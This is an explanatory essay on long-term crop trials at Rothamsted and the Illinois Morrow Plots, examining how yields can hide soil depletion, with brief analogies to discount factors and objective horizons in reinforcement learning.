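# Objectives that erode their own future: evidence from long-term crop trials and from AI systems

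## What can a field trial lasting decades show that a single harvest cannot?

In a long-term field trial, researchers give the same plots the same treatments for decades and record both the crop and the soil. The oldest one still running is Broadbalk, a wheat field at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in Hertfordshire, England. John Bennet Lawes, who owned the estate and manufactured fertiliser, began it in the autumn of 1843 with the chemist Joseph Henry Gilbert. According to Poulton, Johnston and colleagues in *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK*, Lawes and Gilbert wanted to know how much grain land like this could yield, how long it could sustain that yield, which soil constituents would run short first, and how far the answers would apply to other arable land in the country.

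A single good harvest gives some evidence of how much a field can yield but almost none of how long that yield will last, because a field can produce a full crop while losing what later crops will need. Similarly, a farmer, a firm or a trained computer program that maximises some quantity now may be using up what that quantity depends on later. Crop trials are useful for thinking about this problem because few other experiments have tracked both an output and its source for more than a century.

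### How a long-term trial works

Farm workers in the 1840s ploughed Broadbalk in ridges, always in the same position, which left strips about 300 metres long and either 3.8 or 7.5 metres wide. Lawes left one strip untreated as a control, gave another 35 tonnes of farmyard manure per hectare, and gave the rest various combinations of nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and other nutrients. Within a year the experimenters realised that they had put the control right next to the manured strip, so they narrowed the manured strip and laid a wide path between the two. They also grew wheat on the whole field every year, which was unusual at the time but kept differences between treatments from being confused with differences between crops.

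For the first eight years, Lawes and Gilbert changed the treatments on many strips to suit the current question. From 1852 they kept most treatments the same from year to year. A slow effect needs a constant treatment to build up, so a strip that gets manure one year and ammonium salts the next cannot show what thirty years of either would do.

Staff measure the crop every year and the soil much less often. Before the 1990s, the main soil samplings were in 1865, 1881, 1893, 1904, 1914, 1936, 1944, 1966 and 1987–88, and some of these left out some plots. Lawes and Gilbert sampled to a depth of nine inches (23 cm), although ploughs then reached only four to six inches. They later regretted the choice but kept to it, because samples from different depths would not have been comparable. The choice turned out well, because modern ploughs on the field reach about 23 cm.

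The experimenters also kept the samples. Perryman, Castells-Brooke and colleagues (2018), in *The electronic Rothamsted Archive (e-RA)*, put the collection at more than 300,000 items, including soil, grain, straw and fertiliser. Lawes and Gilbert expected methods of soil analysis to improve and wanted old samples available when they did. In 2000, Rothamsted staff reanalysed many of the soils from 1865 to 1944 with current techniques, so differences between old and new soils need not reflect changes in laboratory methods. Some soils from the 1840s and 1850s were unusable because they had been stored moist. The archive has also allowed research that nobody could have planned in 1843. Other scientists have extracted the DNA of leaf-blotch fungi from archived wheat going back to 1844 and found that long-term changes in the DNA followed national emissions of sulphur dioxide.

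Nobody planned for the trials to last 180 years. According to *The importance of long-term experiments in agriculture* (Johnston and Poulton, 2018), Lawes seems to have considered stopping them because of their cost. A dispute of some twenty years with the German chemist Justus Liebig over where plants get their nitrogen probably kept the trials going.

### Why the trials have to be long

By 1882 Lawes was arguing that field experiments must run for many years because weather changes yields so much from one season to the next. The statistician Ronald Fisher, whom Rothamsted hired in 1919, quantified this variation in *Studies in Crop Variation* (1921). He used 67 years of yields from 13 Broadbalk plots to separate three kinds of variation: year-to-year swings, a steady decline that he attributed to the soil, and slow rises and falls that fitted neither pattern.

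One plot, which received mineral fertiliser and a double dressing of ammonium salts, averaged 31.4 bushels per acre (about 2.1 tonnes per hectare), but its yield declined by 0.144 bushels a year. The typical year-to-year swing, mostly from weather, was about seven bushels, roughly fifty times as large, so a farmer could not have seen the decline by comparing one harvest with the next. Over 67 years the decline added up to nearly ten bushels. Fisher calculated that a chance run of worse seasons would produce a decline that large only about twice in a thousand trials.

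Slow rises and falls in yield are a harder problem because they look like soil exhaustion. On the plot with farmyard manure, where Fisher found no convincing steady decline, the average yield was about 40 bushels around 1860, fell nearly to 30 around 1876, and returned to about 40 around 1897. His best explanation was weeds. Hand-weeding the field had taken 714 days of boys' labour in 1853, and compulsory schooling later took the boys away from this work. Someone who saw only that plot's yields from 1860 to 1876 could easily have concluded that manured land wears out.

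Fisher got around this by comparing neighbouring plots over the same years. The slow rises and falls affected these plots in roughly the same proportion. Weather affected them unequally, because some treatments left the wheat much more sensitive to a bad season, but the plots had all been through the same seasons. The difference between their average yields over those years is therefore far more trustworthy than a comparison of one plot's earlier and later years.

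The difference in yield between two farming methods can also take many years to measure reliably. In *Long-term research avoids spurious and misleading trends in sustainability attributes of no-till*, Cusser, Bahlai and colleagues analyzed a 29-year trial in Michigan that compares conventional tillage with "no-till", in which farmers sow directly into the previous crop's stubble. They examined every run of three or more consecutive years as if it were a separate study. Over the full period, no-till yields rose relative to tilled yields. Among runs shorter than ten years, 45 showed a statistically significant trend in the yield difference, but nine of those showed the opposite trend to the full record. It took 15 years or more of yield data to get a consistent result.

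Those nine mistakes are not independent, because the runs overlap heavily, and they all come from one site. But *How long do population level field experiments need to be?* applied the same method to experiments on plant and animal numbers across the United States' network of long-term ecological sites, and nearly half of them needed ten years or more to produce consistent results. The analysis included only experiments that had lasted more than a decade, so the proportion may not hold for field experiments in general.

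### What the trials cannot show

Broadbalk's design does not follow two rules of modern experiments, replication and randomisation. Replication means repeating each treatment on several plots, so that the experimenter can see how much plots differ under the same treatment. Randomisation means assigning treatments to plots by chance, so that better soil does not systematically favour one treatment. Fisher and other statisticians developed these principles in the 1920s, partly from Rothamsted's own data, some eighty years after Broadbalk began.

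Poulton and colleagues accept that this limits the statistics, and they do not estimate errors for their soil measurements. They argue that the strips are large enough to attribute the trends to treatment rather than to where each strip happens to lie. That seems reasonable for large differences that grow over decades, but the argument is weaker for small ones.

*A new Rothamsted long-term field experiment for the twenty-first century* (Li, Storkey and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial meant to improve on earlier ones. It compares 24 cropping systems at two sites with different soils, using square plots because they have smaller edge effects than long, thin ones. Every stage of every crop rotation is present every year, so no crop's result depends on one season's weather.

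A small plot cannot capture erosion, which happens across slopes and whole landscapes, and better statistics would not fix this problem of scale. Wheat yields could hold steady on a level experimental field while the same type of soil washed off nearby hillsides.

The people who run these trials also intervene to keep them going. At Broadbalk they have spread chalk to counter acidity, left sections unsown to control weeds, and switched to newer wheat varieties. A steady yield there is therefore evidence about land under competent management, and new varieties can raise yields regardless of the soil's condition. To account for the effect of new varieties, staff grew an old long-strawed variety beside the modern one on selected treatments from 1987 to 1990.

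### Stocks, flows and a delayed decline

A stock is a quantity that persists from one period to the next and that people can build up or run down. Soil organic matter is a stock, usually measured by the carbon it contains, which is called soil organic carbon. A flow is what a field produces, or a farmer takes, in one period, such as a year's grain. Soil capital means the stocks in a soil that future yields depend on: its depth, organic matter, nutrients and capacity to resist acidity.

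An invented example shows how a flow, the yearly harvest, can stay steady while a stock, the nutrients in the soil, runs down. Suppose a field starts with 1,000 kg per hectare of some nutrient in a form that crops can use. A full crop of 6 tonnes removes 20 kg, and weathering minerals return 5 kg a year. The crop reaches 6 tonnes as long as the season starts with at least 700 kg in the soil. Below 700 kg, the yield and the amount the crop removes both shrink in proportion to the stock.

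| Harvest | Stock before harvest (kg per hectare) | Grain (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| 11th | 850 | 6.0 |
| 21st | 700 | 6.0 |
| 31st | 568 | 4.9 |

For 21 harvests the yield record looks the same as that of a field in balance, but a soil sample taken before the 11th harvest would already have shown a loss of 15 per cent. If the farmer stopped cropping when the stock reached 700 kg, weathering would need 60 years to replace what 20 harvests had removed. If the farmer carried on, the yield would fall towards 1.5 tonnes, the level at which the crop removes only the 5 kg that weathering supplies. Fisher similarly expected each plot on Broadbalk to approach its own constant yield eventually.

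Real delays can be much longer than 21 years. Johnston and Poulton report that in Agdell, a crop-rotation trial at Rothamsted, the yield of fully fertilised turnips took 80 years to fall nearly to that of the unfertilised plot, mainly because of a root disease that thrives in acid soil.

### Objectives and horizons

How hard to work a field depends on the farmer's objective. An objective is the quantity that a farmer or firm tries to maximise, or that engineers train an AI system to maximise. Its horizon is how far into the future consequences count towards it. On the Michigan plots, no-till lost money at first and took 13 years to make up the loss. A tenant who held a ten-year lease from the start of that trial, and wanted to maximise income over the lease, would have earned more by continuing to till.

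A lease limits an objective to rewards before a fixed date, but many objectives instead give rewards gradually less weight the further away they are. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the objective gives to a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. In the invented field, each step is one year and the yield first drops at the 22nd harvest. To a farmer at the first harvest, that drop counts for about 11 per cent of its size if γ is 0.9, and about 81 per cent if γ is 0.99.

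The discount factor, γ, is a standard part of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward, such as the score in a game. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph on the theory, uses 1/(1 − γ) as the "effective horizon", which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when it is 0.99. The length of the horizon in time also depends on the length of a step. If a program chooses an action every second and γ is 0.99, its effective horizon is 100 seconds.

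*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a system with γ at zero as completely myopic because it pursues only its immediate reward. For soil, it is more useful to apply the word loosely and call an objective myopic if its horizon is shorter than the time an action's main effects take to appear. By this definition, a farmer who looks ten years ahead is myopic about a nutrient reserve that lasts twenty years, though not about a fertiliser that acts within one season.

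### Four conditions for a self-eroding objective

An objective is self-eroding if pursuing it runs down a stock that its own later attainment depends on. Short-sightedness alone does not make it so. Four conditions have to hold together:

1. Output depends on a stock. Lettuce growing in a tank of nutrient solution does not depend on the soil under the greenhouse, so nothing the grower does for yield can come back through that soil.
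2. The action that raises output lowers the stock. Manure often does the reverse. On Hoosfield, Rothamsted's barley trial, more than a century of yearly manuring left 2.5 times as much organic matter in the soil as fertiliser did, and for most of that time the yields were similar.
3. The stock recovers more slowly than the horizon. If winter rain refills the soil with water before the next sowing, a crop that dries it out in summer does the following one little harm.
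4. The objective gives no value to what is left. An owner who plans to sell to a buyer who tests the soil has a reason to look after it, even with only a year to go.

Long-term crop trials can directly test how much yields depend on a stock in the soil, and how that stock declines and recovers. On Rothamsted's Exhaustion Land, plots that last received phosphorus and potassium in 1901 yielded 2.9 tonnes of barley per hectare in 1949–63, compared with 1.8 tonnes on plots that had received neither since 1856. The higher-yielding crops were still drawing on nutrients that farm workers had added half a century earlier. Repeated soil samples under fixed treatments show which practices deplete a stock. Part of Broadbalk, uncropped since 1882, has turned into woodland, and soil samples from 1904, 1964 and 1999 help to trace how fast organic matter builds up there.

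Soil samples cannot show whether anyone values what is left in the soil. Poulton and colleagues list economics and farmers' behaviour among the things that researchers generally cannot study with a field trial. An owner who plans to pass the land on and a tenant in the last year of a lease could farm identical strips and get identical soil reports, but only the tenant would have nothing to lose by depleting the soil.

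## Does growing the same crop every year wear out the land?

Broadbalk is the best evidence that cropping a field every year need not exhaust it. Half of the field has grown only wheat since 1843, apart from occasional fallow years, when staff leave it unsown. Its well-fertilised plots now yield about twice as much grain as they did in the nineteenth century. But keeping them productive took a lot of work, and the field had probably lost most of its original organic matter long before anyone measured it.

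### Yields with and without fertiliser

When the trial began, nearby farms on similar land typically harvested about 1.2 tonnes of wheat per hectare, growing it in rotation with other crops. According to Poulton and colleagues, the strip that has had no fertiliser or manure since 1852 has averaged roughly 1 tonne, a poor yield that has nevertheless lasted for more than 150 years.

The unfertilised strip gets some nutrients from elsewhere. Rain and dust brought about 10 kg of nitrogen per hectare a year in the 1880s and about 45 kg by the 1980s, when air pollution was much worse. This supply has since fallen by about three quarters. Yields on the strip have slipped over the same period, and Poulton and colleagues suspect cleaner air is the reason. Crops on the strip have removed almost 1,900 kg of potassium per hectare since 1844, yet the amount in the topsoil that plants can readily use has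 hardly changed. Soil minerals have probably replaced what the crops took, perhaps helped by soil that ploughs dragged in from neighbouring strips.

Until 1967, farmyard manure and a full set of fertilisers (144 kg of nitrogen per hectare, plus phosphorus, potassium, sodium and magnesium) gave equal wheat yields, a little under 3 tonnes per hectare. The manure contained more nitrogen, about 220 kg per hectare, but most of it was in organic matter that microbes had to break down before the wheat could use it.

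In 1968 staff replaced the tall variety Squarehead's Master with a short-strawed one, Cappelle Desprez, and yields on both treatments doubled to between 5.5 and 5.8 tonnes. This increase is weak evidence about the soil, because breeders had produced a plant that puts more of its growth into grain. When staff grew Squarehead's Master beside a modern variety in the late 1980s, the modern one produced up to about 1.5 tonnes more grain in continuous wheat, and 3.5 tonnes more after a two-year break from wheat, but the total weight of grain and straw was the same.

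Staff began using summer fungicides in 1979 and tested larger amounts of nitrogen from 1985. The table gives average yields since then, in tonnes per hectare, for the second wheat crop after a two-year break. "Minerals" means phosphorus, potassium and magnesium, although staff have withheld the phosphorus since 2001.

| Yearly treatment | 1985–90 | 1996–2000 | 2005–12 | 2013–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
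| Nothing | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Manure | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Manure and 96 kg nitrogen (144 kg from 2005) | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Minerals and 144 kg nitrogen | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Minerals and 288 kg nitrogen | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 8.4 |

The first wheat crop after a break yields even more. Poulton and colleagues report yields above 12 tonnes per hectare in some years, and Rothamsted Research's later summary, *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment*, reports that the largest exceeded 13.

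With minerals and 144 kg of nitrogen, yields have not risen since the late 1980s, even though staff have kept switching to newer varieties. Yields appear to have fallen slightly, but the fall is small enough to be chance, and a drop in nitrogen from the air may explain some of it. Better varieties could still hide a slow decline in the soil, so the yields need checking against soil measurements.

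### A field with little carbon left to lose

Glendining, Gregory and Poulton (2025), in *Broadbalk soil chemical properties 1843-2021*, estimate from later changes that the top 23 cm of soil contained 1.00 ± 0.05 per cent organic carbon in 1843, or about 29 tonnes per hectare. They think it unlikely that every strip started at the same level.

Soil carbon on the unfertilised strip has changed little since. It is slightly higher on strips with full fertiliser, because bigger crops leave more roots and stubble to plough in. On the manured strip, soil carbon had reached about 74 tonnes by around 2000. The manure supplies about 3 tonnes of carbon per hectare each year. The soil kept about a third of this at first, but only about 3 per cent as the total levelled off.

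A simple model explains why the gains slowed. Suppose roots, stubble and manure add an amount of carbon *I* each year, and microbes break down a fixed fraction *k* of the carbon already in the soil. The carbon stock then moves towards *I*/*k*, where additions equal losses, and it changes more slowly as it gets closer to that level.

The same model explains why the unfertilised strip lost so little. A map of 1623 shows Broadbalk as arable land, and farming there may go back to Roman times. After centuries of ploughing and small crops, its soil carbon was probably close to the low level that such farming can sustain. Lawes abandoned a corner of the field in 1882, and by 1999 the topsoil under the trees there held about 78 tonnes of carbon per hectare. This suggests that the field in 1843 had little more than a third of the carbon that the same soil can hold as woodland. The comparison may exaggerate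 the loss, because this narrow wood gets extra light at its edges and perhaps extra nitrogen from nearby cattle yards. A trial that started with the first ploughing of Broadbalk would probably have recorded a large loss, as plots on former prairie in Illinois did.

Fertiliser has, if anything, added carbon to the soil. *Soil carbon sequestration enhanced by long-term nitrogen and phosphorus fertilization* (*Nature Geoscience*, 2025) compared Broadbalk plots after 180 years. Plots given phosphorus, nitrogen or both had 10, 22 and 28 per cent more organic carbon, respectively, than plots given neither. Phosphorus alone mostly made microbes more active, so they also breathed out more carbon. Nitrogen helped microbes turn plant remains into forms that bind to soil minerals and last longer.

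These percentages compare plots with one another, not with their own levels in 1843. But the unfertilised strip has stayed near its starting level, so most of the difference is probably a gain since then. The gain is modest, at about 8 tonnes (28 per cent of 29 tonnes), while the manured strip gained about 45. Andy Gregory, a co-author, told Rothamsted Research (2025) that fertiliser can increase soil carbon if farmers manage it carefully to limit its other effects.

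The manured strip has more than twice as much soil carbon as the fertilised ones, yet its continuous wheat yields about the same as wheat given minerals and 144 kg of nitrogen. On another section, ploughing in the straw since 1986 has raised soil carbon by about a quarter of a tonne per hectare a year, with little or no effect on yield.

One strip, however, received manure from 1968 to 2000 and has since had only 192 kg of nitrogen a year. Its second wheats have yielded 1.2 to 1.7 tonnes more than those on a strip with the same nitrogen and no history of manure. Organic matter left over from the manure evidently still helps, partly by releasing nitrogen. Wheat on Broadbalk therefore benefits from soil carbon, but fertiliser can make up for much of the difference.

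### What kept the field productive

Before 1843, farmers dug chalk out of pits and spread a total of perhaps 250 tonnes per hectare on the field to counter acidity. Ammonium fertilisers make soil more acid, and for about a century this chalk neutralised the acid. By 1944 a few patches had no chalk left in the topsoil. Their pH had fallen as low as 5.2 to 5.5, compared with just over 8 on the unfertilised strip, and by the early 1950s the wheat on these patches was visibly unhealthy.

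Staff began spreading chalk again in 1954. Under their formula, a plot receiving 144 kg of nitrogen as ammonium sulphate needed about a tonne of chalk per hectare a year. Poulton and colleagues think that without chalk, wheat would eventually have stopped growing on some plots. Trials where nobody corrected the acidity support this view.

By the 1920s, weeds had cut yields sharply on every treatment because there were too few people to hoe the field. Many farm workers had not returned from the First World War, and others had left for better wages in the towns. From 1926 staff fallowed the field in stages, and from 1931 they left one fifth of it unsown each year, giving up some harvests to protect the rest. Since 1964 they have used herbicides on all but one section, which yields less than half as much as its neighbour on most treatments.

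Yet soil carbon on the weedy section has risen steadily since 1968, because the plough buries a large mass of weeds every year. Wheat on its unfertilised plots does better than on the sprayed section, probably because some of the weeds are legumes, which add nitrogen to the soil.

Staff stopped using summer fungicides on one section of continuous wheat in 1985. Where that section received minerals and 192 kg of nitrogen, its average yield fell from 7.0 tonnes in 1979–84 to 5.4 tonnes in 2013–18, despite the newer varieties. Varieties differ in their resistance to disease, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stopping fungicides.

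One strip has received nitrogen since 1852 but no phosphorus or potassium. Its crops are larger than those on the unfertilised strip, so they remove more potassium, and its topsoil now contains less potassium that plants can readily use. On the section without fungicides, continuous wheat on this strip averaged 4.0 tonnes in 1979–84 but only 2.4 tonnes in 1996–2000. On a neighbouring strip that received the same nitrogen plus minerals, the yield fell much less, from 5.6 to 4.7 tonnes.

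In 2001 staff doubled the nitrogen to 192 kg, but the yield still averaged only 2.5 tonnes in 2005–12, compared with 6.3 tonnes where the soil also had enough phosphorus and potassium. Disease probably makes the shortage worse, because a root fungus called take-all does more damage to wheat that lacks phosphorus.

Some of today's best plots are using up a reserve too, but on purpose. After 150 years of fertiliser, their soil contained far more phosphorus than wheat needs, so in 2001 staff stopped applying it. The crops have been using the surplus, which Poulton and colleagues expected to last until the 2030s. Staff plan to start applying phosphorus again when the amount in the soil falls to a set level.

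### Continuous wheat and a two-year break

Growing wheat every year does harm the crop, mainly because of take-all, a fungus that damages wheat roots so that the plants take up less water and fewer nutrients. Take-all is rarely a problem in the first wheat crop after two years of other crops or fallow.

Poulton and colleagues compared yields of the wheat variety Hereward from 1996 to 2012. At its best, the first wheat after a break yielded 2.6 tonnes per hectare more than continuous wheat and needed 38 kg less nitrogen. The second yielded 0.8 tonnes more, and the third had no advantage. With the next variety, Crusoe, the first wheat's advantage grew to more than 3 tonnes, for reasons that are still unclear.

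Nearly all the damage from growing wheat every year happens within three crops. If continuous wheat were wearing out the land, the continuous plots would yield much less than the third wheat, because they have gone so much longer without a break. After several wheat crops in a row, natural changes in the soil begin to suppress the fungus. Two years without wheat are enough to restore the yield.

Whether the break is worth taking depends on costs and on what the farmer can earn from the other crops. In the Hereward figures, three wheat crops after a break produce 3.4 tonnes more in total than three continuous crops. But a farmer who skips the break gets two extra wheat harvests, which on any well-fertilised plot add up to more than 3.4 tonnes.

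### How many harvests are left?

For years, politicians and newspapers have warned that the world's soils have only a few decades of harvests left. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization highlighted a figure of 60 harvests in 2015, according to FarmingUK's *'Only 60 harvests left' claim is overblown, scientist says*. In 2017 Michael Gove, then the British environment secretary, said the United Kingdom was 30 to 40 years from the "eradication of soil fertility", according to Farmers Weekly's *‘Only 60 years of harvests left’ claim is a myth, says study*.

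In *Do we only have 60 harvests left?* (Our World in Data, 2021), Hannah Ritchie looked for the origin of these numbers and found no scientific basis for them. A figure of 100 harvests seemed to come from a study of soil in city allotments in Leicester, but that study does not include the number.

Paul Poulton, the Broadbalk review's lead author, told Rothamsted Research that such headlines are "not true in a general sense" and that even modest inputs can maintain yields. Broadbalk alone is enough to refute the claim that all farmland is about to fail, but it can't show how much other farmland is as safe, because it has heavy soil, huge past applications of chalk and a research institute looking after it. The point about modest inputs also fits only some of the results. Second wheats given 96 kg of nitrogen with minerals yielded about 4.9 tonnes in 2013–18, and the highest yields needed far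 more nitrogen.

The main threat in many places is erosion, which Broadbalk's small plots cannot measure. Daniel Evans and colleagues gathered 4,285 erosion measurements from 255 places in 38 countries. They calculated how long each soil would take to lose 30 cm of topsoil at its current rate. Of the conventionally farmed soils, 16 per cent would lose it in less than 100 years. But more than 90 per cent would keep it for more than 60 years, and 7 per cent were getting thicker.

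These places are not a random sample of the world's farmland, and yields could start falling long before all 30 cm had gone. Still, the results show that no single figure for the years remaining applies to every soil. Farming methods matter a great deal. Where farmers cultivated up and down a slope, 37 per cent of soils had less than 100 years left, compared with 7 per cent where they worked across it. Evans said in Lancaster University's *Global study reveals time running out for many soils* that the 60-year headlines lacked evidence, but that erosion is still a critical threat.

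### Which of the four conditions does Broadbalk meet?

Whether Broadbalk meets the first three conditions for a self-eroding objective depends on the stock.

| Stock | Does yield depend on it? | Does raising yield lower it? | What restores it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic carbon | Partly | No, bigger crops add to it | Decades of manure or woodland |
| Chalk | Yes, once little is left | Yes, with ammonium fertiliser | Spreading more chalk |
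| Phosphorus and potassium | Yes | Yes, unless staff replace them | Fertiliser |
| Soil with little take-all | Yes | Yes, if the farmer grows wheat every year | Two years without wheat |

Organic carbon fails the second condition, because the fertiliser that raised yields also raised carbon. Soil with little take-all fails the third for any farmer who looks more than a couple of years ahead, because it recovers too quickly. Chalk, phosphorus and potassium meet the first two conditions, and they would meet the third if nobody bought replacements. The old chalk lasted about a century, longer than almost any farmer plans for.

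The fourth condition, that the objective places no value on what is left, does not hold at all. The staff want the experiment to continue, so they have a reason to pay for chalk and to leave land unsown even when doing so does not help the current harvest. Broadbalk's wheat has depended on stocks that farming can exhaust, but the people in charge have had the money and the motive to replace those stocks.

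## Can yields rise while the soil declines?

Yields can rise while the soil declines, as they did for decades in the Morrow Plots, a trial begun in 1876 on the University of Illinois campus in Urbana. Broadbalk offers little evidence on this question because its soil had little carbon left to lose. The Morrow Plots lie on prairie soil with about 46 cm of dark topsoil, and in 1904 the top 15 cm still contained about 2.1 per cent carbon, roughly twice the estimate for Broadbalk in 1843.

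### How staff have treated the plots

Manley Miles, a professor at the University of Illinois, laid out ten half-acre plots. The university later built an observatory on two of them and sowed others with grass, so only parts of three remain. According to the University of Illinois Agricultural Experiment Station's *The Morrow Plots*, one has grown corn (maize) every year since 1876. The second alternated corn with oats until 1966 and has alternated corn with soybeans since. The third has had a three-year rotation of corn, oats and hay since 1901. The hay was usually clover at first and has been alfalfa since 1954.

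Until 1904 the plots differed only in their crops. Staff then began giving the southern half of each plot manure, limestone and phosphate, and left the northern half untreated. In 1955 they started applying nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and lime to part of the untreated land. Corn there received 168 kg of nitrogen per hectare until 1967, when the rate rose to 224 kg. That year staff also stopped manuring some of the southern land and instead gave its corn 336 kg of nitrogen per hectare, a rate they kept for thirty years.

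Staff also changed how they handled the stalks and straw. Before 1955 they removed both from every plot, so only stubble and roots went back into the soil. From 1955 they left the stalks on most of the newly fertilised land, and from 1967 they left them on all of it.

### What the yields did not reveal

*Morrow Plots Treatment and Yield Data* (Morrow Plots Data Curation Working Group, 2022) records planting, treatment and yield since 1888, but not soil carbon. Comparing yields with the soil therefore requires laboratory results from other work. *The Myth of Nitrogen Fertilization for Soil Carbon Sequestration* (Khan, Mulvaney and colleagues, 2007) reports carbon measurements from archived 1955 soil and fresh 2005 soil. *Synthetic Nitrogen Fertilizers Deplete Soil Nitrogen* (Mulvaney, Khan and Ellsworth, 2009) does the same for nitrogen.

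In the table, the corn yields are averages for seven years between 1967 and 2005 when all three plots grew corn. The soil figures are for the top 46 cm. All amounts are in tonnes per hectare. "Heavy fertiliser" means the land that had received manure until 1966.

| Crops | Treatment | Corn yield | Soil carbon, 1955 and 2005 | Soil nitrogen, 1955 and 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn every year | None | 2.9 | 94, 98 | 8.5, 7.6 |
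| | Fertiliser | 8.6 | 94, 94 | 8.5, 7.3 |
| | Heavy fertiliser | 9.2 | 120, 109 | 9.9, 8.7 |
| Corn and soybeans | None | 5.3 | 118, 112 | 10.0, 9.2 |
| | Fertiliser | 10.4 | 118, 112 | 10.0, 9.3 |
| | Heavy fertiliser | 10.5 | 125, 103 | 10.6, 8.8 |
| Corn, oats and hay | None | 6.5 | 121, 110 | 10.4, 9.3 |
| | Fertiliser | 11.7 | 121, 116 | 10.4, 9.5 |
| | Heavy fertiliser | 11.0 | 145, 122 | 11.5, 9.7 |

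In the corn and soybean rotation, the harvests did not reveal which of the two fertilised soils had lost more carbon. The two treatments yielded almost the same, 10.4 and 10.5 tonnes, but one soil had lost about 5 tonnes of carbon since 1955 and the other about 22.

Yields also rose while the soil declined on land where staff applied nothing. Corn yields there fell from 1888 until the mid-1930s, then rose under all three cropping systems. The Agricultural Experiment Station attributes the rise to better technology, especially the hybrid corn that staff began planting in 1937. Droughts in 1933, 1934 and 1936 had made the lowest yields even lower, so some of the recovery was due to better weather. Meanwhile, organic matter in the soil continued to fall, though more slowly than before, and plant-available phosphorus dropped by about half between 1955 and 1977.

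Decades of plant breeding may have done little more than offset what the soil had lost. According to *Introduction to the Morrow Plots*, a guide to the dataset, the plot with corn every year produced 54.3 bushels per acre in 1888, the first year with recorded yields. That is about 3.4 tonnes per hectare, more than the 2.9 tonnes that the plot's untreated part averaged with modern hybrids. The 1888 yield is a weak benchmark because it comes from a single season.

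### Why better technology hides a decline

Fertiliser and hybrids raise yields in ways that depend less on organic matter. Fertiliser supplies nitrogen that a crop would otherwise get mostly from organic matter, so a shortage in the soil limits growth less. Modern hybrids can also grow closer together if they have enough nutrients. On the fertilised land, staff raised the planting density from 20,000 or 30,000 plants per hectare to 69,000.

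A yield record combines the effects of technology and soil in one number. For small changes, roughly:

yearly change in yield ≈ gain from technology + *e* × change in the stock

Here *e* is the percentage by which yield falls when the stock falls by 1 per cent. As an invented example, suppose that technology adds 1.5 per cent a year to yield, the stock shrinks by 1 per cent a year, and *e* is 0.4. Yield then grows by about 1.1 per cent a year. After 50 years the yield is 72 per cent higher and the stock 39 per cent smaller. The farmer is harvesting 18 per cent less than the same technology would have produced on the original soil, but harvest records don't show this loss.

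If technology stopped improving, yields would start to fall, and the drop would seem sudden to anyone who had watched only the harvest. To detect the soil's decline earlier, someone has to sample the soil or hold the technology fixed, as Rothamsted staff did with their old wheat variety.

It is hard to say how large *e* is on the Morrow Plots. Without fertiliser, corn in the three-crop rotation yielded 3.6 tonnes more than corn grown every year. With ordinary fertiliser the gap was still 3.1 tonnes, and adding 50% more nitrogen did not close it, so fertiliser did not fully replace the benefits of the rotation. But the rotation also breaks disease cycles and adds nitrogen through the legume, so the yield gap does not measure the effect of organic matter alone.

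*Discovery*, the University of Illinois' summary of its findings, states that fertiliser alone cannot maintain productivity indefinitely. That may be right, but the plots have not yet shown it. Yields of fertilised corn have risen even where corn has grown every year, although they are lower than in the rotations.

### Did nitrogen fertiliser cause the loss?

For decades, many agronomists expected fertiliser to build up soil organic matter, because bigger crops leave more stalks and roots. Khan and colleagues argued that the Morrow Plots contradict this. On land growing corn every year, they estimated that crop remains had added 276 tonnes of carbon per hectare since 1955 with ordinary fertiliser, and 81 tonnes without it. Yet the fertilised soil contained no more carbon in 2005 than in 1955. On the heavily fertilised land, carbon fell significantly under all three cropping systems.

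Their explanation was that staff had applied 60 to 190 per cent more nitrogen than the grain removed, and that the surplus helped microbes decompose both crop remains and older organic matter. Mulvaney and colleagues found that soil nitrogen had fallen too. Where corn grew every year with ordinary fertiliser, staff applied 10.8 tonnes of nitrogen per hectare over 51 years and crops removed 5.8. Despite this surplus of 5 tonnes, the soil lost 1.2 tonnes, so about 6 tonnes must have escaped into water or air.

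Keith Reid, a soil fertility specialist at Ontario's agriculture ministry, objected to the carbon argument in *Jumping to conclusions about 'soil carbon'* (2008) because the heavily fertilised land had previously received manure and therefore started with more carbon. In the *I*/*k* model used for Broadbalk, ending the manure removed a large part of the yearly additions, *I*, so the carbon stock could fall even if nitrogen did not affect *k*, the fraction that microbes break down.

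The comparison between untreated land and land with ordinary fertiliser avoids this problem. Each pair was a single plot until 1955, so it shares a starting sample. Over the next half-century, the untreated soils lost an average of 4.4 tonnes of carbon per hectare and the fertilised soils lost 3.4. Both lost an average of 0.9 tonnes of nitrogen per hectare. If ordinary rates of fertiliser had been destroying organic matter, the fertilised soils should have lost more. One of the untreated soils, in the three-crop rotation, lost a statistically significant amount of carbon without ever receiving nitrogen fertiliser.

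This comparison also has a flaw, because staff began returning the stalks to the fertilised land twelve years earlier than to the untreated land. The extra stalks should have helped the fertilised soils and could have hidden some harm from nitrogen.

Nafziger and Dunker (2011), in *Soil organic carbon trends over 100 years in the Morrow Plots*, analysed a longer series of samples from the top 15 cm. They also found a small net loss, averaging 1.1 grams of carbon per kilogram of soil from 1955 to 2008 across all treatments. The soils that started with the most carbon tended to lose the most. In the corn and soybean rotation, carbon fell by 15 to 19 per cent between 1968 and 1998, whether the land received ordinary fertiliser, heavy fertiliser or manure. Since carbon fell about as much on the manured land as on the rest, surplus fertiliser is unlikely to be the main reason. The switch from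 oats to soybeans in 1967 is a more plausible reason, because the manured land had also grown legumes among the oats, which staff ploughed in.

Khan and colleagues also gathered results from other nitrogen fertiliser trials, most of which showed falling soil carbon. But Reid noted that only six of the 25 studies had tested different rates of nitrogen, and that losses in those six were much the same at high and low rates. In individual trials, more nitrogen sometimes went with smaller losses and sometimes with larger ones. Nebraska land with corn every year lost 5.0 tonnes of carbon per hectare with 90 kg of nitrogen and 2.9 tonnes with 180 kg, while a Minnesota site lost 11.8 tonnes with 83 kg and 16.4 tonnes with 166 kg.

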